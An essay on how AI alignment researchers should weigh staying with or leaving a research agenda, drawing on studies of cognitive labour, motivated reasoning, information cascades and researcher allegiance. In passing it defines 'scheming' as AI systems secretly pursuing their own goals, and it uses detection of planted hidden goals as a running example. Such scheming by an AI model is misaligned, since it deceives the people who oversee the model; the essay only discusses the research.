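When two agendas are almost equally promising, the field gains a lot from people who stay on the slightly worse one. When the odds favor one agenda 90 to 10, the field gains nothing from people staying on the other, and if there are only 20 researchers, the last few on the weaker agenda should leave.

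In this model, a researcher doesn't have to be stubborn to stay with her agenda. If she cares about the field's success, she can say that her agenda has a 49 per cent chance and stay because the other one is crowded. But she needs to know roughly how many people are on each agenda and how much one more would help. Models of this kind can also be fragile. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, whose work appears on the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* project page, argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's model changes its behaviour.

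Stubbornness does some good in a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2010. His scientists choose repeatedly between two methods, one very slightly better than the other, and always use the one they think is better. They learn from their own results and from those of the colleagues they hear from. Groups settled on the worse method more often when everyone saw everyone's results than when each scientist heard from only two others. An unlucky early run could persuade the whole group to drop the better method, and then nobody produced the evidence that might have changed their minds.

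Giving the scientists very strong initial opinions reversed this result. The group in which everyone shared results did best, because its members kept trying both methods until the evidence was overwhelming. But when stubborn scientists also heard from few colleagues, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that groups benefit from transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends.

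His historical example was peptic ulcers. On the usual account, a large 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach and led doctors to abandon, for decades, the correct theory that bacteria cause most ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*, searched the medical literature of the preceding decade and found that researchers had largely abandoned the theory before Palmer published. They add that it may be hard to find other real cases in which sharing too much information did harm.

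The model's result is also narrower than it first appeared. According to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), limiting communication helps only in a small range of cases where learning is especially difficult. Alignment may well be such a case, since researchers get so little feedback, but nobody has measured whether it is.

The more general idea, that groups benefit from keeping several solutions in play for a while, has held up better. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many different things help groups in this way, including inertia in individuals. In the network models of *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, moderate confirmation bias often improves group learning, but a stronger form can damage it.

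A researcher can use these models to justify staying only under demanding conditions. Her agenda must still be a serious contender, and other people must be exploring the alternatives. Stubbornness on the most crowded agenda reduces diversity. She must publish her failures as well as her successes, and enough evidence must eventually change her mind. The field also needs time to settle its disagreements, so an argument for staying that works with twenty years left may fail with three.

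Even a researcher who meets all of these conditions is justified only in working on her agenda, not in exaggerating its chances. In Zollman's model, the scientists exchange results, not opinions, so the benefit doesn't depend on exaggeration. In the 20-person model, a funder who hears the true probabilities can aim for the best division. If members of every agenda say theirs has an 80 per cent chance, the funder learns nothing about how to divide the money. Some people may need an inflated belief to get through a bad year, and perhaps the field benefits from their persistence, but a funder should still discount their estimates.

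People disagree about whether projects in practice are abandoned too late or too early. In *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous poster on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good) worries that their community now admires quitting too much. A project with a 20 per cent chance of a very large success will usually look like a failure early on. Someone from AIM, an organisation that helps start charities, replied that most founders still persist too long. He would expect a group of six new charities to do far more good if the weakest two closed after two years and their staff and money moved to the best two. The poster answered that the money might do more good elsewhere but the people might not, since successful charities already attract strong applicants. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, if an equally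 good person would otherwise have taken the researcher's place on the rival agenda, her move adds much less than 14 units a year, though the same correction applies to the 10 she produces now.

### Curiosity without a theory of change

All of these calculations assume that a researcher can predict, at least roughly, how useful an agenda will be. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has made what he called a provocative claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He was responding to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now recommended choosing work by its theory of change and checking it on proxy tasks. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had worked out the theories. Ngo fears that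 researchers who must always justify their impact will avoid the open-ended curiosity that leads to such discoveries.

The team had anticipated a version of this objection and conceded much of it. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do, and they thought some fraction of the field should do it. But they expected such work to be over-represented already, relative to its value, because many researchers find it most appealing. They therefore thought the next researcher choosing what to work on should probably move towards practical problems.

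Newton and Darwin are weaker evidence for following curiosity than they seem, because we mostly remember the curious people whose work succeeded. Suppose 1,000 curiosity-driven projects produce nine breakthroughs and 50 planned projects produce one. Curiosity then accounts for 90 per cent of the breakthroughs, yet a planned project is more than twice as likely to produce one. The real numbers could favour either approach, and a breakthrough from curiosity might be far more valuable. Newton and Darwin also had no deadline for their work on mechanics and evolution, while alignment researchers may have one.

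The team's reply also has a gap. People's enjoyment of a kind of work explains why there might be too much of it, but nobody can tell whether there is too much without knowing what the work is worth, which is the point in dispute. Practical work has attractions too, such as clear results and a grateful employer. The reply is probably right as a warning to someone choosing her own work, since her enjoyment will make the case for curiosity look stronger than it is. It is less convincing as a claim about how the whole field should divide its people.

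Ngo's argument can justify staying with an agenda that has no theory of change. But a researcher who defends her agenda by saying that nobody can foresee which work will matter has no grounds for confidently claiming that hers will.

### Telling an asset from a sunk cost

Gwern quotes a blog commenter's advice to pretend now and then that you have just been teleported into your present situation. A researcher can apply this by imagining that a stranger wakes up tomorrow with her skills, code, colleagues and unpublished results, but without her history. This separates her assets, which the stranger would find useful, from her sunk costs, which the stranger would not have.

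An asset is a reason to stay only if it is worth more on the present agenda than on the alternative. The invented researcher who is trying to detect hidden goals in AI models might sort hers like this:

| What she has | Useful to the stranger? | Worth more on this agenda? | Reason to stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for finding planted goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge of which methods have failed | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
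| General skill in running experiments | Yes | No | No |
| Two colleagues who would move with her | Yes | No | No |
| Four years of effort | No | No | No |
| A public promise that the method would work | No | No | No |

The stranger might still want to keep the promise if funders would punish the agenda's other researchers for her leaving. Her reason would then be the future punishment, and she can estimate how likely that is.

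The researcher should also be able to predict how each asset will change her output. "I know this area" is hard to check, but if she says "With this code I can test six new models by June, and without it I could test one," she can see in June whether she was right. If the code has sat unused for a year because newer models broke it, she shouldn't count it as an asset.

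## Professional identity and group loyalty

Besides her code and skills, a researcher may have gained a job, a reputation, most of her friends, and her view of herself as someone who takes the risk from AI seriously through her agenda. Deciding that the agenda doesn't reduce risk would endanger all of these, so she has a strong motive for identity-protective cognition. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, used this idea to explain why Americans still disagree about factual questions, such as whether people are warming the climate, when good evidence is easy to find.

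### What a belief costs

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that one voter's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, so she isn't harmed by being wrong. But if her friends treat that opinion as a sign of group membership, she may lose their trust by disagreeing. It then makes sense for her to read the evidence in whatever way keeps her in good standing, although a country where everyone does this will struggle to agree about shared dangers. Kahan and colleagues think that very few facts ever become signs of group membership. Americans don't divide over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

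This account fits an alignment researcher less well. Her opinion of her agenda determines how she spends her working life, so a mistake about it does matter. But most of the harm falls on other people, and she may never learn of it, whereas she would notice within a week if her colleagues became less friendly towards her.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

If people reason in order to protect their standing, those who reason well should be better at it. Kahan and colleagues therefore predicted that people who are good with numbers would divide more sharply along political lines. They asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of invented results. One version described a trial of a skin cream:

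| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream did worse than people who didn't, although the large number in the first cell suggests that it works. Of the 298 people who used it, 223 got better, or 75 per cent, compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't, or 84 per cent. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. For the remaining participants, the table showed whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and in cities that hadn't.

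Overall, 59 per cent of participants gave the wrong answer. People with high scores on a numeracy test did better on the skin cream problem, and their politics made no real difference. On the gun ban problem, however, Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. The gap was 25 points for people with low scores. The 20-point difference between those gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so the extra polarization among highly numerate people might be large or very small.

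Their explanation is that numerate people do the division only when the quick answer is unwelcome. When they like the quick answer, they stop there and get the problem wrong. Less numerate people also want to escape unwelcome answers but are less able to do the division. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical critique, objects that this describes a motivation to reason, not motivated reasoning. On that reading, wanting to escape an unwelcome answer affects whether people do the arithmetic but doesn't bias how they do it.

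Even taken at face value, the experiment doesn't show that greater numeracy makes people less accurate. High numeracy raised the chance of a right answer by 21 to 32 percentage points when the answer was welcome and by 3 to 11 points when it was unwelcome, though the smaller increases could be due to chance. The two sides moved apart because numeracy helped people mainly when they liked the right answer.

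### What survived replication

The finding became famous but has replicated poorly. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced it, six that failed to, and three with mixed results. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, were among those who failed, although they found motivated reasoning in general. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether theirs was a convincing replication. Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters have suggested that small, unrepresentative samples could explain such failures.

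Stagnaro and colleagues answered that objection by testing 2,355 people on five political topics, using a panel that one of the original authors had accepted as representative enough. People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, and most of this gap remained after controlling for what they already believed about the topic. But numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was actually larger among the less numerate half (about 19 points) than among the more numerate half (about 2 points), though that difference could be chance.

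Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, also found no evidence among 1,000 adults that numeracy strengthens the influence of political identity. In an unplanned analysis, they did find that it strengthened the influence of people's existing opinions, even about skin cream, which has nothing to do with group loyalty. But Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same effect and didn't find it, and Yu and Opfer's participants did no better overall than chance. *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, a 2024 study, suggests that skill helps. Careful thinkers were better at spotting fallacies on both sides, and their advantage was greatest for fallacies that supported their own views.

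The newest evidence measures each person's bias separately. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked 1,359 Germans to judge 20 claims about climate and migration as true or false. The correct answer suited the left for half of the claims and the right for the other half, so a biased person would do better on one half. The strength of this bias correlated at only 0.15 with political knowledge and 0.01 with education.

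So people tend to favor their own side, and skill doesn't reliably remove this bias. The evidence that expertise makes it worse is weak, consisting mainly of Kahan's original result, Taber and Lodge's finding that politically knowledgeable students were more biased, and small correlations like the 0.15. An alignment expert shouldn't assume her expertise has made her impartial, though none of these studies tested experts on their own subject.

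Much of what looks like group loyalty may also come from shared values. Germany has several parties, so Stolp and colleagues could partly separate people's party from their political values. Party alone explained 28 per cent of the variation in which way people were biased, but it added only 2 percentage points after the researchers accounted for values. Similarly, two interpretability researchers who dismiss the same critique may be protecting their standing with each other, or they may share an outlook on science that drew them to interpretability.

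### Hope and doom

Alignment researchers' professional and private lives overlap a good deal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that nearly every researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company. Some live with, date and talk online to other members of the community almost exclusively. A researcher there who decides that her agenda has failed may have to explain that decision to the people she lives with.

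Group loyalty can favor optimism or pessimism, depending on the group. In a group formed around a method, loyal members are expected to believe the method will work. Other groups pride themselves on facing bad news, so a hopeful result can seem naive to them. Someone who has told friends for ten years that alignment is nearly impossible has as much to lose if a method works as its inventor does if it fails.

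Transformer quotes a group of researchers who see this danger in work on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. They compare this work with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, and warn that people who are sincerely worried about AI may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour as rogue. They add that a small, tight-knit group of authors wrote most of the papers. That is a good reason to check the experiments carefully.

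Hope and doom can also distort the same estimate in opposite directions. Suppose the invented researcher's 6 per cent is the chance that her work would prevent a disaster that was otherwise coming, and that the evidence supports a 20 per cent chance of such a disaster. Her work then removes

0.20 × 0.06 = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points of risk. If her friends' pessimism leads her to put the chance of disaster at 40 per cent, the result doubles to 2.4 points. If the same pessimism makes her think that hardly anything works, and she halves her 6 per cent to 3, the result returns to 1.2. Her impact claim would look sensible although both numbers behind it were wrong by a factor of two. She would then make poor decisions about anything that depended on only one of them, such as whether to tell a government that disaster is likely.

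### Counting one opinion many times

A group can become overconfident even if none of its members has a stake to protect. Researchers don't have time to check every argument, so it is sensible for them to give weight to people who have thought about a question for longer. The problem arises when they decide whose expertise counts.

Suppose ten equally able researchers have independently assessed her agenda, five in favour and five against, and each opinion deserves a Bayes factor of 1.5. The opinions cancel out, and if she began at 50 per cent she should stay there. But two of the critics strike her as naive, largely because they reject something she finds obvious, so she ignores them. The remaining opinions multiply her odds by

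1.5⁵ / 1.5³ = 2.25

which raises her estimate to 69 per cent. It can be reasonable to think less of someone's judgment because he disagrees with you about something you know well. But she has used her own opinion to choose the experts and then treated their agreement as further support for it, so she has counted her opinion twice.

Other people's opinions can also be counted more than once. Suppose an admired researcher runs a careful test that favours the agenda by a Bayes factor of 3, and announces that the agenda is promising. Four colleagues say the same because they trust him. A newcomer who gave the agenda a 20 per cent chance should now give it 43 per cent, because only one person has tested it. If she treats the five endorsements as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 3⁵, or 243, and arrives at 98 per cent.

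In an information cascade, people follow the opinions they have heard even when their own evidence points the other way, so their stated opinions no longer reveal that evidence. In a standard model, two favourable opinions are enough to start one. Researchers assess an agenda in turn, each thinking at first that it is as likely to be good as useless. Each has a private hunch that is right two times in three, hears what everyone before her has said, and announces her own view, going by her hunch if there is a tie. If the first two people are in favour, the third should be too, even if her own hunch is unfavourable, because two favourable hunches outweigh one unfavourable one. The same is true for everyone after her.

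If the agenda is in fact useless, the first two hunches will both be favourable one time in nine:

1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

If the first two people disagree, their views cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. Overall, the group has a one in five chance of settling on a useless agenda, however many people join it. If a hundred researchers each wrote down their hunch before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost never be wrong. Loyalty isn't needed to explain the cascade, because every member of it reasons correctly. Real researchers exchange arguments as well as verdicts, which should make cascades more fragile if people with doubts mention them.

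In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as ones about Swiss geography, and let them revise their answers over several rounds. Only some of the students saw what others had answered. Those students' answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. The students had little reason to be loyal to one another, and they earned money for being accurate, so a research community with shared heroes could plausibly do worse. It could also do better, because researchers can ask colleagues why they believe something, while the students saw only numbers.

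One partial remedy is for researchers to give two estimates, one based on their own reading of the evidence and another that also considers what others think. A newcomer can then combine the first estimates from several researchers without counting anyone's judgment twice. These estimates will never be fully independent, since researchers can't entirely forget what colleagues they admire believe.

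### Hendrycks's charge

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks deference of this kind did serious harm. According to Transformer, he has called the surge of interest in circuit-tracing mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. In an online comment thanking a researcher who had publicly lowered his hopes for the approach, Hendrycks urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship" of Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. He said the approach had dominated for years and that its disappointing outcome was entirely foreseeable.

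So many readers marked their disagreement that Hendrycks added a note saying he was surprised and asking which parts they rejected. One person replied that hero worship could be a problem but that heroes also help people form their own ambitions. Another defended the community's attention to exceptional people, arguing that in many fields a few individuals achieve far more than everyone else. This reader conceded that the community sometimes treats rare geniuses as if their impact were infinite, and that it overvalues theory compared with simple methods that work.

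The disagreement is poor evidence either way, because a community would reject the charge of deference whether or not it was true. Hendrycks has a better claim than most to have foreseen the outcome, because he left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems that he helped write in 2021. That also gives him a stake in saying that others should have foreseen it. Interpretability could also have become dominant without deference, if many people had independently found the early results exciting.

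A research agenda's popularity isn't by itself evidence that its supporters are uncritically devoted to it. Mooney's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* reprints Kahan's warning that explaining a belief by motive is circular if the only evidence is that the belief was useful.

### Telling loyalty from justified trust

People will probably find an argument more persuasive when an admired researcher has signed it, but either loyalty or justified trust could produce that effect. Justified trust should depend on how good the researcher's judgment has been, whichever agenda she supports. A training programme could test for loyalty by asking senior researchers to predict the results of forthcoming experiments and scoring their predictions. It could then choose two researchers with equally good scores, one from the fellows' own agenda and one from a rival agenda, and find an argument that both accept.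 Half of the fellows would read the argument under one researcher's name and half under the other's, with the scores shown. If the fellows found the argument more persuasive under the name from their own agenda, loyalty would be the most likely explanation, although they might also know good things about that researcher that the scores don't capture.

A rougher test, which needs no experiment, is to watch how colleagues react when an admired researcher turns against their agenda. They may reasonably trust her judgment a little less, since they still have their own reasons for disagreeing with her. But if they trusted her because she was usually right, they should also become less confident in the agenda and want to know what changed her mind. If they stay just as confident and decide she was never much of an expert, while praising the insight of a critic who has just joined their side, their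 trust probably depended on which side she was on.

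## How well scientists judge their own work

Scientists are a better guide to how alignment researchers judge their own work than voters or students are, because scientists have more training in weighing evidence and more to lose by doing it badly. Nobody has scored the accuracy of scientists' claims about how much their work reduces a risk. The closest evidence, apart from how alignment researchers have responded to their own disappointing results, comes from scientists answering easier questions.

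### Predicting what reviewers will decide

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked everyone who had submitted a paper in 2021 to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, how likely it was to be accepted. The question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, which was about 21 per cent. The median of the 9,907 answers was 70 per cent, and the conference then accepted 25.8 per cent of submissions.

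About half of the answers were 75 per cent or higher, and more than one in twenty were 100 per cent. Predictions of up to 35 per cent were fairly accurate. Above that, predictions had no relation to the paper's outcome, so an author who said 90 per cent was no more likely to succeed than one who said 50.

Rastogi and colleagues also gave the authors Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower is better. Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores

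0.5² = 0.25

whatever the reviewers decide. The most senior group, authors whom the conference had invited to oversee other reviewers, scored 0.33. Ordinary reviewers scored 0.36. The people who run the process were therefore worse at predicting it than someone who always answered "fifty-fifty".

Reviewing is very noisy, which explains part of this. The conference sent a tenth of its papers to two independent committees, and they reached different decisions on 23 per cent of them. If both committees accept 25.8 per cent of papers, then the first accepts and the second rejects about 11.5 per cent. A paper that the first committee accepts would have a chance with the second of

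(25.8 − 11.5) / 25.8 ≈ 0.55

An author who knew that one committee liked her paper should still have given it only about a 55 per cent chance with another. The typical author gave a higher chance than that to a paper nobody had reviewed. Noise in reviewing can explain why the predictions were uninformative, but not why they were so high, because an author who knows that reviewing is noisy has more reason to stay near 21 per cent.

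Self-selection doesn't explain it either. Authors submit the papers they think are good, but that was also true of the earlier submissions that the 21 per cent came from.

Authors were much better at comparing their own papers with one another than at judging their overall level. When an author had ranked two papers by scientific contribution and the conference accepted only one, it was the higher-ranked paper 66 per cent of the time. On the figures above, someone who guessed from another committee's decisions, tossing a coin whenever that committee had accepted both papers or neither, would pick the accepted paper about 70 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, since two papers by one author are probably more alike than two drawn at random, but it suggests that authors rank their own work nearly as well as a committee does.

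There may be no correct ranking. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed 32 per cent of the time, which careless reviewing can't explain.

Only 26.7 per cent of the possible answers came in, and optimists may have been keener to reply. The respondents' papers did about as well as everyone else's, with 27 per cent getting in. Even if the missing answers had averaged exactly 25.8 per cent, the overall mean would have been

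0.267 × 67.7 + 0.733 × 25.8 ≈ 37

per cent, which is still too high. Some authors may also have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers, although the organisers had promised that they wouldn't.

Forecasting whether a paper will be accepted is far easier than estimating the impact of research. The decision arrives four months after the deadline, anyone can look up the past acceptance rate, and many authors have been through the process before. Dividing every impact claim by three would still be rash, because nobody can overestimate a 60 per cent chance threefold. Odds are better for comparing overestimates across different probabilities. Going from 25.8 to 70 per cent multiplies the odds by about 6.7, which is close to Herd's guess for a typical thinker. We can't tell from the survey how much of that overestimate came from hope and how much from ignoring the base rate.

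### Changing one's mind after a replication

The best evidence that scientists judge fairly comes from psychologists who watched other laboratories repeat published experiments. In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) followed 1,096 psychologists, all graduate students or more senior. Each read summaries of three findings that large replication projects were testing. For each finding, they estimated the size of the effect and the chance that it exceeded 0.1 standard deviations, the cutoff for a trivial effect. They also said how much they wanted the finding to hold up. Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the replication results and answered again.

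McDiarmid compared the new answers with those of an ideal Bayesian who trusted the replication. One worked example concerns a psychologist who expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85 per cent sure that it exceeds 0.1. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, its standard deviation must be about 0.145. The replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The model weights each figure by its precision, which is one divided by the variance:

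1 / 0.145² ≈ 48 and 1 / 0.05² = 400

so the combined estimate is

(48 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.05) / 448 ≈ 0.07

with a standard deviation of about 0.047. That leaves a 27 per cent chance that the effect exceeds 0.1, so she should drop from 85 per cent to 27.

The real psychologists moved a long way, but not far enough:

| Direction in which the replication pointed | Average belief before | Average belief after | What the model advised |
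|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 63 per cent | 28 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Up | 68 per cent | 80 per cent | 97 per cent |

Measured in percentage points, the psychologists' confidence in a finding moved about 60 per cent of the way to the model's figure when the replication went against the finding, and about 40 per cent of the way when it supported the finding. Part of the shortfall may be sensible, because a psychologist who thinks the replication tested something slightly different should give it less weight. But those who gave the replication top marks for quality and similarity also moved too little. Their confidence ended at 17 per cent when the model's figure was 4 per cent, and at 83 per cent when it was 98 per cent.

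McDiarmid looked for signs that motive was responsible and found very few. One randomly chosen group had said in advance what they would believe after various possible results. They then changed their beliefs slightly more than they had predicted, whereas the people in Lilley and Wheaton's study had been more open-minded about hypothetical facts than about real ones. There was only a trace of evidence that people who believed strongly in a finding became more critical of the replication's methods after seeing an unwelcome result.

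Personal investment also mattered very little. Psychologists who wanted a finding to survive lowered their belief more than others did after unfavorable results. They may have started with stronger beliefs and so had more room to lower them, so McDiarmid also compared people who had started from the same belief. Among them, each extra point on a five-point scale of investment was associated with a final belief about 2 percentage points higher. This analysis wasn't planned in advance and only just reached statistical significance. If the effect is real, someone who strongly wanted the finding to hold up would finish about 4 percentage points above someone with no preference.

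Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021) conclude in their commentary on the research, *Can scientists change their minds?*, that personal investment doesn't undermine updating. That is a fair reading, and it counts against the assumption that scientists can't be moved by evidence against what they want. But hardly any of the participants can have been judging their own experiments, and hoping that somebody else's finding survives is only a mild investment. They may also have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind, and tried harder than usual to be open-minded. McDiarmid cites one study that comes closer to the situation of a researcher with an agenda. Panagiotou and Ioannidis reported in 2012 that when a meta-analysis gave mixed results, scientists whose own studies had found a significant effect were more likely than methodologists to believe in a strong effect.

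The replications were also unusually hard to argue with. They had large samples, as many as 7,000 people in one case, and reported a number that bore directly on the original claim. According to Kunda, people believe what they want only if they can make a respectable case for it, which is hard to do against evidence like this.

Conceding may also have done little harm to the psychologists' reputations. In *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) surveyed members of the public, students and researchers. They found that a scientist's reputation depended more on how she responded to a replication than on whether her original result was true.

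Alignment researchers seldom get evidence this good. A large independent test on models with planted hidden goals would come close for the researcher looking for such goals, but it would be evidence mainly about the first of her four steps.

McDiarmid also tested whether knowing about bias helps psychologists update their beliefs. Those who rated themselves as experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning updated no better than anyone else. Psychologists who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility did slightly better.

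### Many teams with the same data

Scientists have more room for error when they analyse the data themselves. In a many-analysts study, the organisers give many independent teams the same dataset and question, then compare the results.

In the Many-Analysts Religion Project, 120 teams tested whether religious people report higher well-being, and all but three found that they do. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* (Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2024) compared how plausible some of the teams found this idea before and after analysing the data. Of the teams that answered, 45 per cent had become more convinced, 10 per cent had become less convinced, and the rest had not changed their view. The share that thought the idea plausible rose from 74 to 95 per cent.

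Belief in the hypothesis should have risen, because the data supported it. These figures therefore don't by themselves show that teams talked themselves into a conclusion. If expectations had biased the analyses, teams that expected an effect should have reported larger effects, but they didn't. The correlation between expectation and reported effect size was −0.11, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.21.

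It was a weak test, however. Only 42 teams answered, about a year after the project had ended, so the 10 per cent who became less convinced were just four teams. Nearly everyone expected the same result and then found it, which left little variation that could reveal a bias. Sarafoglou and colleagues present the numbers only to illustrate how to use their questionnaire.

Researchers disagreed much more when they analysed a dataset on immigration. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

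The original analysis found that the researchers' characteristics didn't explain the differences. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, argue that it was bound to miss the effect of politics, because it adjusted for each team's statistical choices. If politics influences the choices, then comparing teams that made the same ones hides the influence. (Comparing only people who smoke equally would likewise hide the harm done by cigarette advertising.)

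Without adjustments, the average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a gap of 0.033. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, but not for their statistical choices, the gap grew to 0.085, equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd. Five choices, such as whether to count foreign-born residents or yearly net migration, accounted for 68 per cent of that gap. Other participants, who marked each team's methods without knowing its results or identity, gave lower marks to teams at both political extremes than to moderate ones.

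Only nine of the teams were anti-immigration, and the finding was soon disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, attribute it to how Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines. Four teams were each placed alone in a category. A statistical adjustment for discipline fits such a team perfectly, so the team contributes nothing to the estimated effect of politics. These four had produced 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis, and once Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the teams, the effect was no longer significant. The essay *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that 81 of the 84 models in their wider search showed no clear effect.

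In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusion. They had run 883 models of their own and found an effect in 88 per cent, by a fairly lenient standard of significance. So the large collection of models each side chose supports that side's position.

The unadjusted gap is small, and the larger one depends on a debatable way of sorting four teams, so the effect is best treated as unproved. It is also unclear which answer a pro-immigration researcher would want because, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programmes.

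Two experiments that Borjas and Breznau describe are easier to interpret, because the experimenters assigned the conclusions at random. In the older one, by Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed one of two versions of a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in whether the activists were better or worse adjusted than other students. Left-leaning reviewers gave higher marks to the version in which the activists were better adjusted. In the other experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the design of an invented study more highly when its conclusion suited the liberal left. Prior beliefs may explain some of this, but the participants in both experiments were trained researchers judging identical methods.

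The immigration analysis is the task most like an impact claim. The teams made dozens of defensible choices, as the consultant did when valuing a medical device, and nobody could tell them afterwards whether they had been right. But their politics were at stake rather than their careers, and they weren't analysing the data for their own papers.

### Loyalty to a therapy

Psychotherapy researchers often have more at stake. A researcher may develop a therapy, train others in it, and then run the trial that compares it with a rival. A researcher's preference for one of the treatments in such a comparison is called researcher allegiance.

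Early estimates of its importance were enormous. In 1999, Luborsky and colleagues found that allegiance explained 69 per cent of the variation in outcomes, a figure that Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) repeat in a review of the risks to replicability in psychotherapy research. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, later reviewed 30 meta-analyses. According to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *The Problem of Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Research*, they found a fairly robust association of moderate size. If "moderate" has its usual meaning of a correlation of about 0.3, allegiance goes with

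0.3² = 0.09

or 9 per cent of the variation. To reach 69 per cent, the correlation would have to be 0.83.

Even a well-established association between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and favourable results doesn't show that allegiance distorts the results. Researchers may prefer a therapy because it works better, in which case fair trials would favour it too. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues call this the true efficacy hypothesis in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* It is as hard to rule out as it is to tell motivated reasoning from a well-informed prior, and for the same reason. Nobody can settle the question by randomly assigning allegiances to researchers.

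If researchers simply favour the treatments that work better, the link between their allegiance and their results shouldn't be stronger in sloppy trials than in careful ones, since poor measurement usually blurs a real relationship. In *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, Munder and colleagues examined 79 comparisons of treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* reports that they found a stronger link where the methods were weaker. This indirectly supports the bias explanation, though weak trials may differ from strong ones in other ways. Another review, *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research*, distinguishes a possible confound from a proved cause, and that caution still seems right.

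Several of the likely mechanisms involve no misjudgment of the data. An enthusiast may assign the more committed therapists to her own therapy and let people poorly trained in the rival treatment deliver it. Patients who receive the rival treatment then do recover less, and she reports this accurately. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* adds that disappointing results may stay unpublished, and that double-blind trials are impossible because therapists always know which therapy they are giving.

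An alignment researcher can do the same thing without noticing. Suppose she spends four months tuning her detection method and an afternoon setting up the simple baseline she compares it with. Her method wins, and anyone who reruns her code will get the same result, but the comparison is still weak evidence of which approach is better.

Making a comparison fairer can change its result. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a meta-analysis of humanistic therapies, cites earlier work which found that non-directive supportive therapy for depression was as effective as other psychological treatments once the analysts had controlled for allegiance. The same article describes trials in which advocates of each therapy plan and supervise their own side. The equivalent in alignment research would be to let a baseline's supporters tune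 it.

### How the measurements compare

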